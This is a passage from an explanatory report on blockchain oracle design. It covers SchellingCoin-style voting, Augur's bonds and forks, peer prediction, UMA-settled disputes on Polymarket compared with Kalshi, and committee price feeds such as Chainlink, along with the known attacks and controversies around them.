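In the third repair, proposed by Paul Sztorc, each voter puts down a deposit, and the closer the vote, the more of it the minority loses. A bribe then has to cover the lost deposit. If the deposit is 100 coins, the briber must be ready to pay 50 voters more than 5,000 coins in total, instead of 55 coins. A successful attack still costs the briber nothing, so the repair only makes it harder to find a briber rich enough to make the promise believable.

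Nobody knows how often real voters would take such an offer. An attacker could likewise promise Bitcoin's miners slightly more than a block reward for working on a losing branch, yet Bitcoin has survived. Buterin suggested that altruism might explain this, and that voting schemes might survive for the same reason.

### Bonds and forks

Even if the reports don't reveal who lied, people who know the answer can still act on it. In his other 2015 essay, Buterin proposed that when voters disagree, the program should split into two copies, each with its own currency. One copy rewards those who voted "late" and the other those who voted "arrived". Users then take their next question to whichever copy they trust, which leaves the liars with a currency few people want. He admitted that this is a formalized reputation system.

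Users can't choose between copies for every question, so he proposed splitting the system only when someone raises an alarm. Anyone who thinks a vote went wrong can do this by depositing 50 times the normal reward. In his example, a person who votes against the majority and raises an alarm loses 60 times the normal reward if the majority was truthful, but gains 55 times the reward if it lied. If users reliably choose the honest copy, voting truthfully is the only equilibrium.

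Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019) describe such an oracle in *Augur*. Augur is a prediction market on Ethereum, where people bet on future events, and holders of its token, REP, decide the outcomes. One person reports first and stakes some REP on the answer. Anyone can then dispute it by staking more on a different answer. The required bond is 2*A* − 3*S*, where *A* is all the REP staked so far and *S* is the part already on the answer that the challengers support. If the first report, that the ship arrived, carries 100 REP and nothing is yet staked on the answer that it did not, challengers must stake 200 REP on that answer.

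| Event | REP added | Total on "late" | Total on "arrived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report: "arrived" | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Challenge: "late" | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Challenge: "arrived" | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| Challenge: "late" | 600 | 800 | 400 |

If nobody challenges "late" within a week, it becomes final. Those who backed "arrived" lose their 400 REP. Augur destroys a fifth of it and shares the other 320 among the 800 staked on "late", a return of 40 per cent. The formula produces the same return however long the dispute lasts, so people who know the truth can expect to profit from contesting a lie. Many people can also pool their tokens to fill one bond. (UMA, a later oracle, also uses bonds but settles disputes by a vote of token holders instead of a fork.)

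Once a bond reaches 2.5 per cent of all REP, Augur forks into a separate "universe" for each possible answer. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of them. They can't move back, and tokens left behind are locked permanently. The universe that attracts the most REP decides the disputed market. Peterson and colleagues expect gamblers to avoid a universe whose reporters lied, so its tokens would earn no fees and lose their value. A lying majority would therefore win the vote but be left with worthless tokens, a penalty that a simple majority vote can't impose.

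Their Market Cap Security Theorem sets out when this is enough. The forking process has integrity if attackers can't get enough tokens to win, or if an attack costs them more than it brings in. Let *P* be the price of REP, *P_f* its price in a false universe, and *S* now the share of all REP that moves to the true universe. Let *I_a* be the money in Augur's undecided markets and *I_p* the money in outside bets that settle by Augur's answers. The process has integrity if and only if either *S* > 1/2, or both *P_f* < *P* and the total value of REP is greater than (*I_a* + *I_p*)*P* / ((*P* − *P_f*)*S*).

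If false tokens are worthless and half of all REP moves to the true universe, the REP must be worth more than twice all the bets. Peterson and colleagues allow for outside bets half as large as Augur's own, which raises the requirement to three times Augur's bets, and they aim for five times. Augur adjusts its fees weekly, between 0.01 and 33.3 per cent, to push the value of REP towards that target, but it may not reach it. A big sporting event can bring in bets faster than the fees adjust.

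REP was trading at about 78 cents in January 2026, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. By the threefold rule, its 11 million tokens could protect less than 3 million dollars of bets. A redesign called Lituus would create new tokens after a fork and auction them, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. Its designers estimate that this would raise the cost of an attack from 92 per cent of the oracle's total value to about 134 per cent, but that total is small, so an attack would still cost little.

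Augur's first fork came in 2026, over a market tied to NASA's Artemis II mission to the Moon. *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated promotional article in The Defiant, presents the fork as a live test. Micah Zoltu, who co-wrote the Augur paper, told The Defiant beforehand that Augur's old interface no longer loaded properly and that people were building basic tools for holders to take part. A fork that supporters arranged can show that the software works, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a rich coalition has much to steal.

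### Voters who don't look

Voters can also give wrong answers without being bribed. If the answer to nine questions in ten is "yes", a voter who always votes "yes" will usually agree with the majority without checking anything. If every voter does this, the oracle returns "yes" for every question and still pays them all.

ASTRAEA, designed by Adler and colleagues, uses two groups to prevent this. Voters put down small deposits before the program assigns them a question at random. Certifiers choose their own questions and put down large deposits. When the two groups' majorities agree, the program rewards those who sided with them and takes the deposits of those who didn't. When the majorities disagree, or a question has no certifiers, voters get their deposits back without a reward. Any certifiers lose their deposits, on the grounds that they chose the question.

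Certifiers' rewards come from two separate funds, one for "true" answers and one for "false". Suppose the "true" fund holds 1,000 coins and pays out a tenth of its balance for each true statement. Certifiers share 100 coins for the first true statement, 90 for the second, and so on. If most statements are true, that fund shrinks and certifiers have more to gain by looking for false ones, so always voting "true" should stop being profitable.

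Random assignment also makes it harder to buy a particular answer. With 20 equal votes per question and honest voters who are right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 6 times in 10,000. An attacker with a quarter of all the votes raises that to nearly 13 per cent per question, and is almost sure to corrupt at least one of a hundred open questions. With 100 votes per question and 95 per cent accuracy, the same attacker has less than one chance in 100,000 of corrupting a given question.

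Adler and colleagues argue that honest play is an equilibrium if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong after allowing for the attacker's share. They acknowledge that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to coordinate their votes and certifications. They assume that voters' mistakes are independent, so their calculations don't cover a false news report that misleads everybody at once. Random assignment also protects less against a briber who promises money to whoever draws the question, although the certifiers may still block the false answer.

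Merlini, Veira and colleagues propose a simpler remedy in *On Public Decentralized Ledger Oracles via a Paired-Question Protocol*. Anyone who asks a question must also submit its opposite, such as "the ship arrived by 1 June" and "the ship did not arrive by 1 June". Each voter is randomly assigned a single question. If the two majorities give opposite answers, voters gain if they agreed with the majority on their question and lose if they didn't. If the majorities give the same answer, as they would if everyone always voted "yes", the voters get nothing and the person who asked forfeits a bond.

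Suppose eleven people vote on each question, honest voters are right three times in four, and rewards and penalties are both 1 coin. An honest voter earns about half a coin per question on average, while a single lazy voter among them earns about a twentieth of a coin.

Merlini and colleagues prove that honest voting is an equilibrium if voters use only their own opinion of the statement. They also point out that voters who can tell which question of a pair is the negative one can beat the scheme by all voting "yes" to the positive question and "no" to the negative. The answers are then always opposite, so everyone gets paid without checking whether the statement is true. Careful wording can disguise the negative question, but some statements are hard to negate without an obvious "not".

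An attacker with most of the votes would also make a profit. Requiring a larger majority, such as 70 per cent, before anyone gets paid makes the attack less attractive but doesn't prevent the false answer. Merlini and colleagues define a correct answer as the one a randomly chosen voter is most likely to believe. If most people are wrong about something, the oracle will be wrong even if every voter is honest.

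### Scoring reports against each other

Rewarding people for voting with the majority penalizes an honest person who sees something unusual. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for collecting honest product reviews, is meant to correct this by paying more for agreement on a surprising answer.

Suppose two inspectors separately check each crate in a cargo of fish. Both are careful, but spoilage is hard to spot. Out of every 100 crates, both find spoilage in 10 and both find the fish fresh in 58. They disagree about the other 32, and each inspector is the only one to find spoilage in 16 of those. So each inspector finds spoilage in 26 crates and fresh fish in 74.

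Suppose two inspectors check the same 100 crates. Each finds spoilage in 26, but only 10 of those are crates where both find it. If agreement on any answer pays 1 coin, an inspector who finds spoilage does better by lying. Assuming the other inspector reports truthfully, saying "spoiled" earns 10/26 = 0.38 coins on average and saying "fresh" earns 0.62. Dividing the reward for each answer by how common that answer is makes agreement on "spoiled" pay 1/0.26 = 3.85 coins and agreement on "fresh" pay 1/0.74 = 1.35. The inspector who finds spoilage then earns 1.48 on average by saying "spoiled" and 0.83 by saying "fresh", so telling the truth pays more.

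| What the inspector found | Average pay for "spoiled" | Average pay for "fresh" |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilage | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| Fresh fish | 0.83 | 1.06 |

Each inspector now earns the most by reporting what they found, provided the other does the same, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to know the true state of the fish.

But inspectors can earn more in other equilibria. Honest inspectors earn 1.17 coins a crate on average, while two who always say "spoiled" without opening anything earn 3.85. The designer can fix this by measuring how common each answer is in the reports on other crates. Inspectors who all give the same answer every time then earn only 1 coin a crate, less than honest ones. But they could still agree to call every even-numbered crate spoiled and every odd-numbered one good. Each answer then comes up half the time, the inspectors never disagree, and they earn 2 coins a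 crate. Whenever reporters can find a cue that is easier to agree on than the truth, they can earn more by following it, just as voters can by spotting the negative question in a pair.

Outside payments are another problem. An inspector who finds spoilage earns 0.65 more by reporting it than by hiding it. If the seller offers 100 euros for the word "fresh", the scheme has to multiply all its payments by at least 155 euros to keep the inspector honest. Infochain, an Ethereum oracle that Naman Goel, Boi Faltings and colleagues described in 2020, applies payments of this type to reporters who have outside reasons to lie. Andreas Veneris's group in Toronto has designed an oracle that scores voters by peer prediction instead of majority agreement. Peer prediction suits repeated observations of similar things, such as crates or air-quality readings, better than a single election or one ship, because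 one-off cases have no record of how common each answer is.

### Making the customers judge

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019), whose research was funded by the foundation behind Augur, rejects paying people to agree with a majority. Schelling points work when people can't communicate, but strangers on the internet can talk freely and bind themselves with smart contracts. They can therefore agree to lie together and collect the reward, and a scheme that pays for agreement can't punish them for it.

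In the paper's simplest design, customers pay a fee to have the token holders in a reporting pool answer questions. The answer with the most tokens behind it wins. The next customer looks at the previous answer, removes every token whose owner lied or didn't answer, and pays only the holders of the remaining tokens. The tokens get their value from future fees, so a removed token should lose most of its price.

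Suppose the pool has 1,000 tokens worth 100 euros each, and removed tokens are worthless. A coalition can force a false answer only if the holders of at least 500 tokens lie or abstain, so it loses at least 50,000 euros. If its members together would gain 40,000 euros from the false answer, including any bets they have placed elsewhere, they would still lose at least 10,000 euros overall. The paper's economic soundness condition requires the cost of forcing a false answer to exceed the total benefit to all reporters.

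The theorems depend on that condition. If it holds and the reporters have produced the true answer, removing the liars' tokens is a best response for the customer. If the customer always removes them, reporting the truth is every reporter's best response, whatever the others do. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. The result also holds for coalitions, a guarantee that SchellingCoin lacks, because a coalition whose losses exceed its gains can't leave every member better off.

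Within a single round, though, the customer gains nothing by removing the liars' tokens rather than those of people who answered honestly. The customer's only reason to do so is to get good answers in later rounds, so other equilibria remain in which the customer does something else. The paper leaves open whether a scheme can make honesty best for every player, regardless of what the others do, when the program itself has no access to the truth.

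The condition is also expensive to meet. Suppose a betting site asks one question a month, the same total is bet each time, and investors want a 10 per cent yearly return on reporting tokens. For the tokens to be worth twice the total bet on each question, yearly fees must be at least 20 per cent of that total. Spread over twelve questions, this is about 1.7 per cent of every bet. With one question a week, it is about 0.4 per cent. It is unclear whether customers would pay these fees.

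The worst difficulty is that the oracle's answers are public, so anyone can run a separate market that uses them for free. If 10,000 euros are riding on the ship inside the system and another 200,000 in a private betting ring, a coalition could spend 50,000 to force a false answer and win the ring's money. The designers can't see those bets or charge fees on them, and *Augur* also treats their size as unknowable. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* calls this the parasite problem and conjectures that no public oracle can solve it, whether one company runs it or thousands of strangers do. Nobody has proved this, but the reasoning is hard to avoid, and it applies equally to a harbour master who is offered 200,000 euros to misreport a ship.

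### When reporters doubt what others know

Most of these schemes assume that the fact is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. On the night of a close election, reporters may each be fairly sure who won but less sure what the others believe. *On the Robustness of Blockchain-Based Oracle Mechanisms* (Mueller-Frank and Xiong, 2025) studies what happens when the fact is only close to common knowledge among reporters.

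An equilibrium is *continuous* if a slight departure from common knowledge changes people's behaviour only slightly. A mechanism achieves *strong continuous implementation* if every continuous equilibrium yields the true answer when the fact is common knowledge, and in at least one of them everybody reports the truth. A payment coin is *implementation invariant* if its price in ordinary money is the same whether the oracle's answer is true or false, and has *positive implementation impact* if it is worth more when the answer is true.

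Some of their results apply only to mechanisms with ordinary properties. A mechanism is monotone if a reporter who switches to the winning answer never makes that answer lose, and label-neutral if it treats all answers alike. It is dictatorial if one reporter alone determines the answer, and democratic if it treats all reporters alike.

| Result | Coin and conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Implementation invariant coin | Every oracle mechanism fails strong continuous implementation |
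| Proposition 1 | Coin with positive implementation impact | Some deterministic mechanism achieves it |
| Theorem 2 | Same coin, two possible answers | Any deterministic, monotone mechanism that achieves it is dictatorial |
| Theorem 3 | Same coin, any finite number of answers | Any deterministic, monotone, label-neutral mechanism that achieves it is dictatorial |
| Theorem 4 | Same coin, chance allowed | Some monotone, label-neutral, democratic mechanism achieves it |
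| Proposition 2 | Same coin, simultaneous reports, chance allowed | In any mechanism that achieves it, at least one reporter can alone stop the true answer from being certain |
| Theorem 5 | Same coin, reporters vote in turn and see earlier votes | A deterministic, monotone, label-neutral, non-dictatorial voting mechanism achieves the sequential version |

Theorem 1 holds for the same reason that SchellingCoin's table is the same whether or not the ship has arrived. If the coin's price doesn't depend on accuracy, pay depends only on what people report. Any reports that form an equilibrium when the ship has arrived, such as everyone saying "arrived," therefore also form one when it is late. So paying reporters in dollars, or in any coin whose price is unaffected by the oracle's mistakes, can't rule out false equilibria.

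The mechanism behind Theorem 4 pays every reporter one coin and picks one report at random as the answer. Each reporter wants the coin to keep its value, so they tell the truth in case their report is picked. But if one of 100 reporters lies, the oracle has a 1% chance of being wrong.

Suppose the ship is late, and Anna, Ben and Clara vote on whether it has arrived. Each voter in the majority gets one coin, worth 1 euro if the oracle is right and 0.60 if it is wrong. If all three vote at once and expect one another to say "arrived", none of them can gain by being the only honest one. Voting in turn avoids this. Anna votes first, then Ben, then Clara. If Anna and Ben have split, Clara decides the result and chooses "late" because her coin is then worth more. Ben can foresee this, so he votes "late" even if Anna has lied. Anna can foresee both of these choices, so she votes "late" too.

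The model leaves out bribes and outside bets. If somebody pays 0.50 for every "arrived" vote, Clara earns 1.10 by lying when the others have split, and the same foresight now leads all three to lie. The theorems don't show that real reporters would end up in a false equilibrium. By Mueller-Frank and Xiong's count, RedStone and Chronicle, two oracle providers without a coin of their own, secured over 7 billion dollars in February 2025. The model also leaves out the risk that such companies lose their reputation or face a lawsuit.

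### Which facts strangers can report

Paid strangers can replace a trusted reporter if enough of them can check the fact cheaply, if liars lose more than they could gain, and if customers notice false answers and leave. The second condition depends on the third, because the reporters' tokens lose their value only when customers leave.

A ship's arrival at a large port could meet these assumptions, and so could most election results. The second-hand camera sale doesn't, because only the buyer has seen what was in the parcel, and strangers would be voting on photographs from the buyer or seller. Adler and colleagues suggest that an oracle could serve as a public jury in such disputes, but jurors who can't check the facts can do little except guess how the others will vote.

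Locher and colleagues' conclusion that somebody has to be trusted therefore applies to the camera, but not in the same sense to the ship. Users of an oracle like Augur don't have to trust any particular reporter, but they depend on other users to know what happened and care enough to abandon a false version. They also have to accept that nobody can count the outside bets.

Security costs less here than in Budish's calculation for Bitcoin, because liars lose capital and not just running costs. If 100 million euros are constantly at stake, the tokens have to be worth more than 200 million, and holders who want a 10 per cent return need over 20 million euros a year in fees. Like the pay of Bitcoin's miners, these fees grow with the amount somebody could steal, whereas a news agency can report an election for the same price however much money depends on the result.

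Public facts are also the hardest for a single reporter to lie about without getting caught. So paying a crowd to report a fact makes most sense when everyone can see the answer but any named reporter would be in danger, for instance when a government that has lost an election could arrest whoever certifies the result.

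## What happened when token holders settled real disputes

So far, paid strangers have reported outside facts mainly to settle bets. Polymarket, the largest blockchain prediction market, takes bets on elections, wars, sports and what politicians wear. When its traders disagree about an outcome, it usually leaves the decision to UMA, a separate service whose token holders vote. By spring 2026, these token holders were ruling on hundreds of disputes a month. The bets and votes are on public ledgers, so journalists and researchers can check who voted for what.

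### From a proposed answer to a vote

Suppose traders on Polymarket are betting on whether a ship will reach Rotterdam by 1 June. They buy and sell "Yes" and "No" shares, and each winning share pays one dollar. When the result looks clear, a proposer submits an answer and puts up a bond. Anyone who disagrees normally has two hours to challenge the answer by putting up a bond too. Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* (2026) puts the challenger's bond at 750 dollars. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final without anyone at Polymarket or UMA having to review it.

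If somebody challenges the first proposal, Polymarket's program discards it and asks for another, so one careless or mischievous challenge can't force a vote. If somebody challenges the new proposal as well, UMA's token holders choose between "Yes", "No", "too early" and "unknown", with one vote per staked token.

Token holders submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards, as in Buterin's SchellingCoin, but they also argue on the chat service Discord, where a large holder can announce a vote before the count. According to Devor's (2026) *Barron's* investigation, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, voting lasts 48 to 96 hours and trading continues throughout. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. A voter can therefore avoid the penalty by correctly guessing the majority's answer, whether or not it is true.

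### How often traders dispute an answer

Disputes on Polymarket are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in April, combines Polymarket's market descriptions, trades and oracle records. It identifies 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1 per cent of those UMA had settled. A later snapshot, up to 1 September 2026, contains 4,334 challenges and 2,122,993 settlements, or about one challenge for every 490 settlements. A market that goes to a vote has drawn two challenges. Polymarket told *Barron's* in May that 0.21 per cent of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous twelve months.

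Traders keep trading after a dispute begins. Jia and colleagues found trades in the 24 hours after the first challenge in 2,347 markets, and the first trade typically came within an hour.

Most votes concern timing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 UMA votes held before June 2026 by their final result.

| Result of the vote | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
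| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

"Too early" means somebody proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. A successful proposal earns a small reward that only one person can collect, so proposers have a reason to hurry. These mistakes do little harm if voters catch them, because the market stays open and somebody can propose an answer later.

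These figures don't measure how often the outcomes were wrong. An unchallenged answer is probably right when a lot of money depends on it, because the losing traders would risk 750 dollars to overturn a wrong one. In a small market, they may not bother. In disputed cases, whatever wins the vote counts as the correct outcome, so a false "Yes" that wins looks the same in the records as a true one. To measure the error rate, someone would have to independently judge a sample of the disputes again.

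### A false answer, an unclear word and a late rule

In March 2025 UMA's voters approved an answer that was false on any reading. A market with about 7 million dollars in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed "Yes" although there was no agreement yet, others challenged that answer, and the voters upheld it. Ukraine signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline. Liu and colleagues use the case as their example of a settlement failure.

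Polymarket described the vote as an unprecedented attack and refused refunds. Press reports at the time said that one holder had cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the total, from three accounts. That was not a majority, so other holders must have voted "Yes" too. Some may have had bets on it, and others may have expected "Yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. Traders who held "No" lost their money whatever the voters' motives were, though those motives would matter to a court.

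The suit dispute of 2025 had no such clear answer. Bettors predicted whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. On 25 June he wore an outfit that the BBC and the *New York Post* called a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. UMA's voters settled the market as "No" in July. The Defiant (2026) put the market's trading volume at about 237 million dollars.

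Liu and colleagues keep such cases apart from manipulation, because it makes no sense to penalise voters for departing from the truth when the question has no single true answer. The only real cure is better wording, which is hard to perfect in advance. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that traders were arguing in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran satisfied a rule that required a "permanent" end to hostilities.

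In the third case, the facts were public before the voting ended. Strategy, an American company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins for about 2.5 million dollars between 26 and 31 May 2026. A Polymarket market had asked whether it would sell any by 31 May, but Strategy disclosed the sale only on 1 June, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), somebody had proposed "No" as the answer before traders noticed the filing. Traders challenged that proposal and then a second "No".

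On 1 June Polymarket added a note to the market page saying that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Two days later, 98.6 per cent of the voting power supported "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

A rule that evidence must arrive by the deadline has some merit, since without one a market might have to wait indefinitely for a disclosure. But Polymarket stated the rule after the deadline, while people were still betting. One trader claimed to have lost 500,000 dollars, much of it on "Yes" shares bought on 1 June. The research arm of Galaxy, a cryptocurrency firm, recommended fixing the criteria for settling a market when it opens.

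The same trader argued that UMA's voters had no choice, because they have to apply the rules as Polymarket writes them. If so, Polymarket had in effect supplied the answer, and we can learn very little from the 98.6 per cent about what thousands of independent judges would have concluded.

Devor describes a bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 that went much the same way. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a voter with roughly a tenth of the vote announced a "Yes" vote on Discord, and with no fresh news the market price rose to imply a 96.5 per cent chance of "Yes". Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, and "No" won.

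Voters lose money if they disagree with the majority, so a public statement from Polymarket gives them an obvious Schelling point. Polymarket can therefore steer a close vote without voting itself, though it presents the voters as impartial arbiters. Anyone who knew on 28 March that the large voter was about to speak could also have profited by buying "Yes" and selling it the next day, whatever the final result.

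### Who casts the votes

Nine wallets had about half the voting power in Polymarket disputes, according to blockchain records that Nicole and Pogkas reported on for Bloomberg in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* (May 2026). In April alone, voters ruled on about 230 contracts with more than a billion dollars in combined trading volume, according to CryptoRank's account of their findings, *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* (2026).

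In the *Wall Street Journal*'s own analysis the same month, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed bets since January. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. They also noted that nothing stops token holders from voting on bets in which they have a stake.

These counts measure slightly different things, but by each of them, about ten wallets can usually decide a dispute if they vote together. The number of people may be smaller, since one person can own several wallets. Schemes that pay strangers to agree depend on the strangers not being able to coordinate easily, but ten people can coordinate in a group chat, without an elaborate bribe.

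The *Journal* also looked for conflicts of interest. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the *Journal* linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five at least one voter had money on the result. The newsletter *Strange Judges* reports more than 300 such disputes over the past year.

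*Barron's* found a much higher share. Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA had settled by vote over four months, and at least one voter had an active bet in 36 of them. If the true share were one in five, a sample of 50 would almost never include 36 such markets, so the difference must come from the methods or the periods covered. The two publications may have matched voters to betting accounts differently. Any such count misses voters who bet from wallets that nobody can link to them, so one in five is more likely to be too low than too high.

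In all 36 markets, the voters with bets voted for the side they had bet on. They may have voted honestly, since somebody who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is "No" will both buy "No" shares and vote "No". A good test would be whether they favored that side more than voters in the same dispute who had no money at stake. Neither newspaper published that comparison.

An earlier DL News investigation has the same limitation. It found that prominent members of one trading chat group had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost. One of them denied wrongdoing and said members often disagree about outcomes. People who study the rules closely would also rarely lose, so the winning record alone does not show wrongdoing.

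### The defence

A small penalty may not keep voters honest if they have bet on the result, although Polymarket argues that the penalty works whatever bets they hold. Suppose a voter has staked 100,000 tokens, worth 51,000 dollars at the May 2026 price of 51 cents, and would lose a thousandth of the stake, or 51 dollars, for voting with the minority. The voter also holds 10,000 "No" shares, which will pay 10,000 dollars if "No" wins. If voting "No" raises that side's chances by even one percentage point, the vote is worth 100 dollars on average, about twice the penalty. So a small penalty can deter a voter whose vote hardly matters, but not one whose vote or public announcement might swing the result.

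UMA founder Hart Lambur told *Barron's* that the votes of people with bets hadn't changed any outcome. If he is right, that is the best answer to the conflict-of-interest figures. But his claim covers only their votes, and a large holder's announcement can also influence other voters and the price.

Another defence is that a corrupt vote would make UMA's tokens less valuable, so large holders have the most to lose. Augur relies on the same argument, but UMA has no fork that would leave liars with worthless tokens. Liu and colleagues object that the expected loss in value is unrelated to what somebody could gain from a particular market, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated. The possible loss is also fairly small now, since all of UMA's tokens were worth about 46 million dollars in May 2026, and the price had fallen 98 per cent from its peak in February 2021.

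The simplest version of Augur's rule requires the tokens to be worth more than twice the bets, so 46 million dollars of tokens could protect less than 23 million dollars of bets at a time. The 345 million dollars traded on the Iran agreement overstates the money at stake, because the same shares change hands many times, but the bets in a market of that size could easily exceed the limit.

These arguments also depend on customers leaving after a bad decision, which they haven't done so far. In June 2026, the month of the Strategy vote, trading on Polymarket's main platform reached a record $10.7 billion, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Customers may not care about a process that affects one market in five hundred, or they may think the disputed rulings were mostly reasonable. Either way, token holders seem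 to lose little from a single bad ruling.

Polymarket also argues that an open vote is more accountable than a single company, which is partly true. Reporters could count the conflicts only because every vote and bet was public, and no outsider could do the same for decisions made inside a company.

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a list of who may propose answers for Polymarket's markets. It began with 37 addresses belonging to staff of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA, and to outsiders with a good record of accurate proposals. The list is meant to reduce premature answers, the most common reason for a vote. By mid-May 2026, there had already been more disputes than in all of 2025, but Polymarket was also listing many more markets, so the count doesn't show whether the list worked. The list didn't change the voting, and according to CryptoRank, Risk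 Labs has paused the governance reforms it had promised.

Devor reports that Polymarket once refunded traders because it thought UMA's voters had got the answer wrong. It gave no refunds in the minerals case. A trader who loses a disputed bet therefore depends for a refund on the goodwill of a company whose terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes.

### Kalshi decides for itself

Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, has no token vote. It is an exchange licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets. Kalshi writes the contracts, checks the outcomes and makes the final decision. A spokesperson told *Barron's* that the company avoids disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event.

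In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl half-time show. She appeared on stage but didn't clearly perform. Kalshi called the appearance ambiguous while Polymarket paid out, according to the headline of an Associated Press report in Fortune. Kalshi settled its contracts at the last price before it had paused trading, so neither side received the full dollar.

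That outcome was arguably fairer than a forced "Yes" or "No", and a trusted operator can reach it quickly, but it annoyed people on both sides who believed they had won. The two companies had the same facts and the same video, but the question was unclear and would have been hard for any judge, so the dispute can't be blamed on a token vote.

Dissatisfied customers have more recourse with Kalshi, a named company that can lose its licence. They can complain to the company and the CFTC, or go to court over a contract governed by published rules. The CFTC supervises the exchange but doesn't usually rehear individual bets, so in most cases the company's decision stands. But an official can ask Kalshi to explain a pattern of bad settlements, which isn't possible with nine anonymous wallets. Kalshi also has no vote to manipulate, although its customers have to trust it not to favour one side.

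The available evidence doesn't show which company makes more mistakes, because UMA's disputes are public while Kalshi settles its own internally. A veteran trader known as Domer told *Barron's* that neither firm had got the process right and that both needed more transparency.

A Polymarket spokesperson told *Barron's* that the company's newer, US-regulated platform doesn't use UMA's procedure. The international platform still uses it and handles most of the trading.

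### The lawsuit

On 3 July 2026 William Wood and Thomas Bush, who held "Yes" shares in the Strategy market, sued Polymarket in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. According to The Block, they accuse it of changing the terms after the event by adding a requirement that somebody confirm the sale before the deadline. They argue that the original rules named information from Strategy as the main source, and Strategy's own filing says the sale took place in May.

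The traders' claims include breach of contract, deceptive practices and false advertising. They want the dollar a share they would have received if the market had resolved to "Yes", further damages and an injunction, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). The defendants include two companies that do business as Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and its marketing chief Matthew Modabber. The Defiant doesn't list the token holders who cast the votes as defendants.

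The case may test whether a company is still responsible for the result when it hands a dispute to an outside vote. Polymarket might argue that UMA's voters made the decision and that its terms of use warned customers about this. The plaintiffs could reply by pointing to the note of 1 June, which Polymarket wrote itself. When the reports appeared in early July, Polymarket had not responded publicly and the court had not ruled on any of the claims.

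## Oracle designs that bring a trusted party back in

Most smart contracts that need outside facts get them without a vote of token holders. Many take prices from a committee of node operators, and some accept a proof that a figure came from a particular website. Newer proposals add a reviewer who can punish dishonest voters, or have a language model read the evidence. Each of these designs prevents some form of cheating, but users still have to trust a particular party.

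### Prices from a committee

Chainlink, the largest supplier of price feeds, provides data to lending and trading programs that hold nearly $100 billion (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Chainlink Labs, which develops the network, describes a group of computers, called nodes, that each watch a source such as the price of ether in dollars. The nodes together sign a report containing their figures, and one or more of them send it to a smart contract. In the version that Nethermind's *Chainlink 2.0* describes, a program then takes the median of the figures.

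If four honest nodes report 1,998, 2,000, 2,001 and 2,003 dollars and three bribed ones report 9,000, the median is 2,003, an honest node's figure, while the average is about 5,000. If one more of the seven were bribed to report 9,000, the median would be 9,000. Users therefore have to trust that most of the nodes are honest, and trust whoever chose them. Chainlink also plans service agreements that set how much each node must stake and how far its answer may deviate.

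None of this helps if the nodes honestly report a price that somebody has manipulated. Suppose a lending program accepts an obscure coin as security and lends up to half its value. An attacker has 10 million coins worth 1 euro each, so the program would lend 5 million euros. Few people trade the coin, so the attacker can push its price to 10 euros for a few minutes by spending 4 million euros on more coins. Every node correctly reports 10 euros, and the attacker borrows 50 million and never repays it. When the price falls back, the lenders are left with coins worth 10 million.

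Something similar happened in October 2022 to Mango Markets, a trading and lending service run by smart contracts. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) recounts that attackers manipulated the price feeds and borrowed far too much against inflated collateral. The loss was more than 100 million dollars. Kota puts that year's losses for such services at over 400 million dollars, from 41 oracle manipulation attacks.

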